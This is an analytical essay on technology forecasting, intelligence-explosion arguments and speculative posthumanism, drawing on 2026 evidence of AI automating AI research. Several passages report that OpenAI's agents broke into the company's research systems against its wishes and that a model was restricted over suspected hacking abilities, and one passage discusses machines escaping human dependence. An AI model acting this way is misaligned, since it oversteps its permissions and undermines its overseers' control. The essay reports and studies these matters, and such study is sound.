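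Nanotechnology has mostly delivered materials and components. Quantum dots, which are crystals a few nanometres across, improve the colours of television screens. The Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines against Covid-19 carry their genetic instructions in fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide, and people have received billions of doses since December 2020. Nordmann guessed in 2007 that new materials were the development to watch, and he compared them with plastics. His forecast was better than the enthusiasts'. Yet a year later he complained that bio- and nanotechnologies "so far haven't affected my life at all". That remark was reasonable in 2008 but would have been a poor basis for predicting the next fifteen years.

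### Biotechnology: longer lives and altered embryos

In January 2006 the *Guardian* described a future thirty years away in which people could expect to live to 110 and would routinely use memory enhancers and brain implants. It called this the most conservative of a range of scenarios. Others went further, including the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

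Life expectancy in Japan, among the highest in the world, is now about 85 years. To reach 110 by 2036, it would have to rise by two and a half years every year. Jay Olshansky, Bradley Willcox and colleagues measured the actual pace in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), using death records from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. They counted a gain of three years per decade as radical life extension. Life expectancy in these places rose by an average of six and a half years over the period, and the gains slowed, especially after 2010. The researchers thought it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men would live to 100 unless medicine slowed ageing itself.

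The slowdown occurred because once most deaths occur in old age, even large medical advances raise average lifespan only a little. Saving an infant may add eighty years of life, while curing a heart condition in a patient of 88 may add three or four before something else kills the patient. Olshansky predicted the slowdown in 1990 and gave this reason for it. The remaining uncertainty is whether ageing itself can be slowed, which was the exception he allowed for. No treatment has yet slowed ageing in people, and thirty years of death records cannot show whether anyone will find one that does.

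Work on embryos has advanced further than work on ageing, though less than talk of designer babies suggests. Several companies now offer to rank IVF embryos by their genetic risk of various diseases, and some include traits such as height or intelligence. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that parents who picked the highest-scoring of ten embryos could expect a gain of about 2.5 centimetres in height or 2.5 IQ points over the average of the ten. Better genetic data would raise those figures, but parents could still choose only among combinations of their own genes.

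The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. Most countries with laws on the subject forbid pregnancies from edited embryos, and the technique can still cause unintended changes to DNA. Gene editing has succeeded in patients who are already born, who do not pass the changes on to their children. Regulators in Britain and the United States approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease in late 2023, and in 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a therapy designed for his own rare mutation. Eight years after the first edited births, embryo editing has not become a medical practice, mainly because of legal and medical caution that a forecast based only on laboratory capability would have missed. Several start-ups said in 2025 that they would study embryo editing.

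### Information technology: where doubt did worst

Machine intelligence, by contrast, advanced quickly. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. Within a year, AI was settling questions that professional mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

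In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. That long-standing conjecture concerns when certain systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

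AI progress has been more regular on practical work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues, 2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. At that rate, it would double three more times between March 2025 and December 2026, reaching eight hours. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is a looser standard than METR's, but it suggests that a simple exponential has predicted progress well here, although the same kind of forecast failed badly for brain implants.

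Success depends on the kind of work. OpenAI reported in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. So a model that can often manage a day of programming still fails at about half of these shorter research tasks. Proofs and programs have an advantage over much other work because a computer can often check the answer. A planner who had assumed in 2006 that machines would remain narrow tools would have been badly wrong by 2026, though none of this amounts to a radical discontinuity.

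### How well forecasters did

Vinge's record is mixed. In 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and by 2023 they did not, at least in any recognisable form. He was right to expect machines to become far more capable, and the latest date he gave, 2030, has not yet passed. One famous forecaster's record proves little, because people remember the forecasts that turned out strikingly right or wrong. Collecting many forecasts in advance and scoring all of them would be a fairer test.

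The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, biological weapons, nuclear war or climate change. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, read other teams' arguments and revised their numbers. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. The main questions concerned catastrophes as late as 2100, which nobody can score yet, but the organisers also asked about nearer events.

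In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute compared these short-range forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. Four of the questions were about AI. One was whether AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the others were about scores on three standard tests, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The table shows the average probability each group had given to AI models doing as well as they did.

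| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a probability of 2.3 per cent does sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone would not prove that the superforecasters had judged badly. The four results together are stronger evidence that they did. If the questions had been independent, the chance of all four milestones being met would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. The questions were not independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so the error is better described as one large mistake than as four. Still, people with a strong record misjudged the trend that mattered most, only three years ahead and after months of discussion.

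The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups across all the short-range questions. It also found that the most accurate short-range forecasters did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-run catastrophe, so their accuracy does not help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

Making every forecast bolder would not have fixed the errors either. The same participants who underestimated AI overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. In the NBIC fields, too, a forecaster in 2006 would have been wrong about implants and lifespans by extending every promising trend, and wrong about AI by dismissing them all. Olshansky did better because he could say what would hold his own field back. Naming an obstacle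 does not guarantee an accurate forecast, though, since Nordmann also named a specific obstacle to communication by implant and researchers found a way round it.

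## Whether intelligence could grow without limit

Forecasting an intelligence explosion is bolder than forecasting test scores, because it means predicting what happens once machines take over the work of improving machines. I. J. Good thought an explosion followed almost from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Such a machine would surpass people at designing machines too, so it could start a chain of ever better ones.

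The claim that the machine would outdo its designers has a small gap. Good compared the machine with individual people, but AI models come from companies with thousands of staff and enormous data centres. A machine could outdo every engineer at such a company and still be less capable than the company as a whole, unless somebody ran thousands of copies of it. The claim that machines designing better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion is more doubtful. Each new design might take longer than the last or bring a smaller improvement.

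Good's forecasts had mixed success. Vinge quotes him as thinking it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Good also guessed that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI models, though not ultraintelligent, are very large artificial neural networks.

### Chalmers's three premises

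Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence, absent defeaters.

Superintelligence here means a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on Vinge's dates. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent machines, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Lacking the ability doesn't count, so the argument fails if better machines prove too hard to design.

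Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to copy its workings. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. A critic can reply that evolution may have needed enormous luck. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He saw software as the main obstacle and thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

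Progress since then has been much faster than he expected, but it doesn't fit his single scale of intelligence well. The models of December 2026 prove theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove, yet fail at some tasks a junior programmer can do, so whether they have reached "human level" depends on which tasks count.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Nor is copying a brain, because even a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger than it did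 in 2010. To reject it, an opponent would have to show that progress stops at about the human level. It might stop there because models learn largely from human writing, but they can also learn from checking their own answers. In chess, machines passed the best human players long ago and kept improving.

The third premise is the most vulnerable, because it relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose every generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence. The number of generations needed is

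ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3

so the forty-ninth generation would be superintelligent. But if the gains halve, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the result is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

and even infinitely many generations would end only 21 per cent above the starting point. Good's argument holds at every step of this second sequence, since each machine does design a better one, yet there is no explosion.

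Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a correlation between that ability and others people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Critics can question whether machines that rapidly become better programmers will also become better at physics, persuasion or government. Chalmers expected enough of these correlations to hold for an intelligence explosion to be important, but admitted that the question was open.

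### A ceiling far above the human level

Some writers have described growth that is unlimited in the strict mathematical sense. Chalmers quotes a 1996 calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. If computing speed doubles every two years of research, and the researchers are computer programs, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, after which speed would be infinite.

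Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out unlimited growth in intelligence, because no machine can use infinite energy. But a limit far above the human level would not remove the concern, and he sees little reason to think that the human brain is close to the limit. Human brains had to evolve to be small enough for a newborn to carry and to need no more energy than a forager could supply. It would be a remarkable coincidence if brains that met these constraints were also close to the best that physics allows.

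In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to estimate how much more efficient AI training could become before reaching a limit. They put a lifetime of human learning at about 10²⁴ elementary calculations, and assume that the first AI able to take over all AI research will need about 10²⁸ to train. On these figures, a person learns ten thousand times as efficiently as the AI. They then allow for improvements beyond human learning, which is limited by a short lifespan and often has no bearing on a person's work. They conclude that training could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient.

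Such a wide range shows how little anyone knows, and Davidson and Houlden say that the estimate involves a good deal of guesswork. A millionfold gain in efficiency is also not the same as a millionfold gain in intelligence. Still, the estimate gives a specific reason to doubt that the ceiling is low. The defender has a harder time explaining how progress would get anywhere near that ceiling.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

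Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth in intelligence that is predicted to follow. His first reason is that such growth has a low prior probability, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who predicts it.

Another is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. His main example is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double the capacity of a chip rose eighteen-fold, so research productivity halved about every ten years. In medicine, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Machines that replaced human researchers would face the same shortage of easy ideas.

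He also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. An AI company that speeds up its programming a thousandfold may still have to wait for a power station to be built.

Physical constraints are the fourth reason. Chip factories cost billions, densely packed transistors overheat, and the smallest are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Engineers may overcome each obstacle, but growth is likely to slow while they work on it.

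His last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Leading chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

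Chess and Go are weaker evidence than they appear, because their Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore multiplies its odds against any fixed opponent by ten each time, so its odds grow exponentially while its rating rises linearly. Chalmers had noticed the same difficulty with his own argument, writing that if it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. The dispute needs a measure of something that affects the feedback loop, such as how quickly machines can do research.

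### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He suggests that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, cannot show that returns stay high through many generations of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different. Both replies are convincing, and the example shows at most that the thesis held once.

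Bostrom gives a more detailed argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divides the effort that goes into improving a machine by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort is high and recalcitrance stays low, intelligence grows quickly. Some of his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are plausible but modest. For instance, engineers could run a machine on better hardware or let it read the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already possesses the Library of Congress, and "this knowledge has only taken us so far". That answer now looks weak, because no human being has read more than a tiny fraction of the library, and training on a large share of everything people have written has greatly improved AI. But this training did not produce superintelligence, so Thorstad's wider point still holds. Bostrom also suggests that one clever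 programming insight might be enough, which, as Thorstad says, is a hope without evidence.

Bostrom's hyperbolic model, in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, requires recalcitrance, the effort needed to gain another unit of intelligence, to fall as intelligence rises. A machine twice as intelligent must need only half the effort. Bostrom supports this with Moore's law, assuming that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort rose eighteen-fold.

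Thorstad's objection is correct, but it weakens Bostrom's argument less than he thinks. A chip that doubles its capacity every two years gains a factor of about three million in 43 years. By 2014, engineers were therefore adding about three million times as many transistors a year to each chip as in 1971, with only eighteen times the effort. Although each doubling took more effort, the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit, so Thorstad's conclusion that it has been rising holds only if intelligence grows far more slowly than the number of transistors. His reply to Bostrom therefore depends almost entirely on his fifth reason.

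### How much research a doubling takes

Research can speed up even as it gets steadily harder, if its results increase the number or speed of researchers enough to compensate. Davidson and Houlden express this condition using a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. They use "software" to mean algorithms, data, training methods and every other source of AI progress except computing power. Software doubles when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an equally capable AI, or when some other improvement is worth as much.

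Suppose that AI does all the research and that computing power stays the same. Each doubling of software then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous doubling did. But the workforce has also doubled, because the same computers now run twice as many researchers. The time needed therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research as the last, and a workforce twice as large needs 1.35 times as long to do it. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 1.59 times as much research, and a workforce twice as large needs 0.79 times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 100 days.

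| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Second | 135 days | 100 days | 79 days |
| Third | 181 days | 100 days | 63 days |
| Fourth | 244 days | 100 days | 50 days |

Ideas become harder to find in all three columns. Progress slows if r is below 1, remains exponential if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. If r stayed at 1.5, software would become infinite after about 485 days. Davidson and Houlden avoid this impossible result by making r fall with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling.

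They also account for researchers duplicating one another's work and having to wait for experiments. With this adjustment, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The table shows the simplest case, p = 1, but their median assumptions make p equal to 0.3. Each doubling at r = 1.5 then still takes 93 per cent as long as the last, so the acceleration is much gentler.

Thorstad's example, the chip industry, is the best-known case of falling research productivity. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about 4.2 times (an eighteen-fold increase), while chip capacity doubled about 21.5 times. With steady growth, total research rises in the same proportion as annual effort, so r was about 5, far above the threshold for acceleration. Progress in chips did not explode, because better chips did not by themselves produce more chip researchers. Falling research productivity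 alone is therefore not an argument against an intelligence explosion, though a steep enough fall would be.

### Estimates of r and the shortage of computing power

No one has measured r for the situation that matters, in which AI does all the research. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of research. They then make five adjustments:

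| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Engineers improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new, larger hardware opens up easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate at first. Only the starting estimate comes directly from data on AI research, and the result is very sensitive to the adjustments made to it. Without the first adjustment, which doubles the estimate, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down. Without the hardware adjustment, r would be about 2.1. Even at the median of 1.2, the acceleration would not last, because r is so close to the threshold of 1. If the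 ceiling were ten orders of magnitude away, r would fall to 1 after a gain of less than fiftyfold.

Even so, Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' worth. Most of this speed-up comes from an initial jump. They estimate that software progress would become about eight times faster if a company replaced each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They count eight years of software progress as four years of AI progress overall, because software accounts for only about half of recent progress. The jump would happen even if the returns parameter, r, were exactly 1. The value of r mainly determines how long the rapid progress lasts.

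The size of the jump depends on how far thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. A company with 900 times as much research labour but the same computers has a nine-hundredth as much computing power per unit of labour. If an experiment occupies the whole data centre for a month, a million more researchers cannot get the result tomorrow. But they may notice beforehand that a smaller experiment would answer the question, or find a bug that would have ruined the large one.

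Davidson and Houlden use a formula in which extra labour always helps, but by less and less. If no work is duplicated, a hundredfold increase in labour would make research ten times faster. In a survey they cite, AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by 40 per cent. That suggests a milder bottleneck than the formula does, but a tenfold cut is far smaller than a nine-hundredfold one. If labour and computing power are close complements, like bakers and ovens, extra labour soon stops helping. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion could continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which is little more than three doublings.

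### What AI did in AI research in 2026

Until recently, almost no evidence on this dispute came from AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Before June, its agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff, but by mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

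People still directed much of the work. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' work. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the agents. The agents clearly helped with technical problems. Several teams that held sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

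In OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' overall success rate was 46 per cent, but it varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents did well at monitoring training but failed 75 per cent of the time on complex code for inference, the running of finished models. A company that automated only the monitoring would soon be held up by the inference work.

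In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If that share took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The rise is more impressive than the August figure, but it is hard to extrapolate. A straight line through the two figures reaches 90 per cent in late 2027, and a logistic curve reaches it early that year. Neither projection allows for the possibility that the last tenth of the work is the hardest to automate.

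This evidence is most directly relevant to Thorstad's bottlenecks. AI has begun to remove one of them, human programming time, while OpenAI names computing power as a limit that may matter more as other obstacles disappear. The evidence also somewhat weakens Thorstad's fifth reason, because the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which is a more relevant measure than a chess rating, has grown exponentially. It doesn't show that his general rule about computing power is wrong, since the companies' computing power has also grown very quickly.

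The evidence from 2026 does not weaken Thorstad's claim that ideas become harder to find. Agent-hours, lines of code and numbers of experiments mostly measure effort, whereas r depends on how much progress a given amount of effort yields. To estimate r, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to compare total research with gains in software while holding computing power fixed. The physical constraints also remain, as does most of the burden of proof. It is no longer extraordinary to expect AI to do much of AI research, but Thorstad never relied on denying that. He doubted that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, and nothing in 2026 tested this.

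Forecasters have nevertheless moved their dates much earlier. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed AI scenarios, reported in "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) that all the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, none of them had given it more than even odds of arriving before 2029. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

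Forecasters badly underestimated AI after 2022, so these dates deserve serious consideration. Full automation of AI research by 2028 would confirm much of Chalmers's first premise and perhaps his second. But faster research is only the first step in the loop, and a company could automate all its research and then find that r is 0.7. Automating research also would not determine how fast the rest of society changes, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect to depend more on people and organisations than on capability.

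The forecasters' exception for a deliberate slowdown is what Chalmers calls a defeater, an obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He thought the most likely defeaters were those in which people or machines choose not to go on. But when he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not prevent research that might lead to an explosion, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. By 2026 some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the industry. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules.

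By then, OpenAI had tried a limited restriction of its own. After its agents broke into the company's research systems in July, it halted one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure systems because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent in the following week. Researchers moved computing power to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

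## Posthuman successors that we could not evaluate in advance

Research may get harder too fast for an intelligence explosion to happen. That wouldn't refute Roden's speculative posthumanism, which doesn't depend on any particular technology or date.

### A weaker claim than the singularity

Roden understands the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a technology for making minds would produce posthuman ones by repeatedly improving on its own results. If that is true, posthumans are possible, but they could be possible even if it is false, because there may be other ways to produce them. Speculative posthumanism, the claim that posthumans are possible, is therefore at least as probable as the singularity hypothesis.

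Another route requires no gain in intelligence. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, imagines people who think together in a shared virtual reality, where thoughts are images and the slightest variation in an image changes its meaning. This medium has no alphabet or vocabulary, so its users might be unable to put their thoughts into sentences. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people can have beliefs, such as the belief that Lima is the capital of Peru, only because they share a language in which to judge whether beliefs are true. If Davidson was right and the users let their language lapse, they would stop having beliefs of this kind. They would have lost a central human capacity and gained one that nobody has now, so Roden prefers the term "alteration" to "enhancement". He admits that the theories behind the example may be wrong.

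His general argument is that natural selection has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and nothing special about the present seems to prevent comparable novelty in future. This is a good reason to think posthumans could appear eventually. However, the human lineage took millions of years to diverge from that of the chimpanzees, so the argument gives a research council no reason to expect posthumans this century.

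### The Wide Human

Roden rejects the obvious way to define posthumans, which is to name something that all humans have and posthumans would lack. Such a definition would make posthumans easier to evaluate. If being human required a capacity for moral deliberation, for example, people could judge in advance how bad it would be to lose it. But Roden thinks science has no use for such essences, since biologists can treat a species as a population with a history, whose members vary. He also rejects Nicholas Agar's suggestion to define posthumans as those who could no longer interbreed with ordinary humans. Genetic engineers can already move genes between species, and machines don't interbreed.

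Roden starts instead from a network of people and their tools, languages and institutions, which he calls the "Wide Human". Cities and financial markets would stop without people, and people need the network to do much of what seems distinctively human. Anyone who does long division, for example, relies on a number system and a method that others invented. Something belongs to the Wide Human as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes to the network in some way.

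"Wide descent" extends ancestry beyond biology. A wide descendant is anything that a technical process produces from some part of the Wide Human or from an earlier wide descendant. A robot built by robots that people built would qualify. Under Roden's "disconnection thesis", a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it either stopped belonging to the Wide Human because of technical alteration or is a wide descendant of something that did.

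### Toothbrushes, pigs and machines

A toothbrush belongs to the Wide Human because it is made in a factory and helps keep someone's teeth clean. Once thrown away, it no longer contributes anything, but it has not become posthuman. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) therefore stipulates that only agents can disconnect, which excludes ruins and discarded phones. His standard for agency is low, since a system need only maintain itself by making use of its surroundings.

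A pet pig is an agent and belongs to the Wide Human. If it escapes and raises young in a forest, it has left the network, but no technical alteration enabled it to leave. The case would be harder if a laboratory edited pigs to resist a disease that kills wild herds, and some escaped and survived only because of the edit. These pigs would be posthuman under a literal reading of the definition. Roden sometimes restricts the term to "powerful" nonhuman agents, which would exclude them, but he doesn't say how much power an agent needs.

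In his original paper, Roden wrote that the AI systems of the time could not disconnect, because people had to build and maintain them and other human artefacts had to power them. That is still true in December 2026, although AI systems now do far more without help. The OpenAI agents that broke into the company's research systems in July acted against its wishes, but they remained part of the Wide Human because they used its computers and electricity. A machine could therefore disobey people and do great harm without being posthuman in Roden's original sense. The agents are a harder case under his 2018 wording, which stresses the ability to "acquire purposes not set by humans".

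A self-maintaining population of machines would be the clearest case of disconnection. Suppose robots in a desert mine their own ore, make their own chips and solar panels, and build their own successors. They would be posthuman even if none of them were as intelligent as a child. If they sold spare metal to people but could manage without the trade, they would still have disconnected, because only things that depend on the Wide Human belong to it. If they had to buy chips from a factory with human staff, the disconnection would be partial, which Roden allows for.

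These robots might change human life very little, which is the basis of Rick Searle's main criticism in *The King of Weird Futures*, a review of *Posthuman Life*. Searle doubts that separation is the most likely source of radical difference. Animals isolated on an island may diverge quickly from their relatives, but modern technology develops everywhere at once, and the Wide Human has the resources to turn a disruptive invention into a transformation. He expects something truly strange to emerge from inside the network, perhaps from military or corporate competition. If he is right, a regulator who watched only for separation could miss the larger change.

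### Accounting and discounting

If posthumans are possible, people who work on the NBIC technologies may be helping to create them. Roden considers whether to assess the ethics of that contribution, which he calls "accounting", or to ignore possible posthumans and consider only the effects on humans and their modestly enhanced relatives, which he calls "discounting". He regards discounting as irresponsible because the stakes could be enormous and present actions would be among the causes. Yet accounting may be impossible for the strangest posthumans. Ethical theories generally apply to beings that can feel pain, or that can form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Vinge suggested that closely connected superhuman minds might have no lasting sense of self. Such a mind might be unable to experience its life as going well or badly.

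Roden illustrates the problem with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents run an economy too fast for conscious people to follow and grind up inhabited planets for more productive uses. As the author, Stross could decide that this was dreadful, but Roden thinks people who met real posthumans could not assume that a world without humans was worse than one without posthumans.

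But people can assess part of this scenario in advance. Destroying an inhabited planet is terrible for its inhabitants, whatever the software's inner life is like. People could not tell whether that inner life made up for the loss, but a government does not need to know that to protect its citizens. The dilemma is more serious when the change is gradual and voluntary, as with the shared virtual reality, because then the main issue is whether the new way of life is better than the old one.

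The reviewers also suggest moral questions that people can ask in advance. Searle argues that any posthumans people create should suffer less than people do. Posthumans that feel no pain, a possibility Roden could raise in reply, would meet this condition. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kasper Raus points out that posthumans could be agents without being moral agents. Roden's account of moral autonomy emphasises reflection and deliberation, which could make highly intelligent posthumans look morally superior. Raus objects that this account leaves out emotion and moral motivation. A posthuman might reason perfectly about what it ought to do but have no inclination to do it.

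### Why Roden thinks people would have to wait and see

Roden argues that disconnection would be "diachronically emergent", a term he takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A property is diachronically emergent if it results from a process over time and nobody can infer it from the process's initial state. In the Game of Life, for example, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and for many starting patterns the only way to find out what will happen is to run the game. Only the first occurrence has to be unpredictable, because once people have seen a process produce a result, they can predict that it will do so again.

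Roden thinks we could not evaluate a disconnection in advance, mainly because it has never happened before and very different technologies might cause it. Nobody can be sure that a technology is feasible until somebody builds a working model, as with controlled nuclear fusion. He compares today's forecasters to people in the nineteenth century, who could not have foreseen the computer industry from the work of the logicians George Boole and Gottlob Frege. In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an abstract of his argument, he suggests that simulation might not help either, because a simulation good enough to predict a disconnection might itself be powerful enough to set off a singularity.

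These are good reasons to distrust detailed descriptions of posthuman life, but they don't show that a disconnection would come without warning. A machine population cannot become independent without sources of energy, raw materials and a way to make complex parts. People can monitor all of these without knowing anything about the machines' experiences. It may therefore be much easier to see a disconnection approaching than to say what the posthumans would be like.

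In the 2013 paper, Roden argues that there are no grounds for calling posthumans incomprehensible in principle. That would be true only if they lay beyond some limit essential to human thought, and he rejects human essences. People might still fail to understand posthumans in practice, but the technology that created posthumans might also create intermediaries. For example, someone who could think both in sentences and in the posthumans' medium might be able to explain each side to the other.

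### From ignorance to an interest in making posthumans

Roden argues that people have an interest in evaluating the posthumans they may help to create, but can do so only once posthumans exist or are emerging. He concludes that people have an interest in making posthumans, or in becoming posthuman themselves where that would help them understand the result.

He has stated this conclusion with varying force. In 2010 he wrote that judging the posthuman requires "becoming just a little posthuman", which people could do through art and literature as well as tests of enhancement technology. The abstract goes much further and recommends an "affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration". There he prefers becoming posthuman to watching others do it, because participants might be able to shape posthuman life, and he describes anything less than a commitment to engineering posthumans as an uninformed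 rejection of their value.

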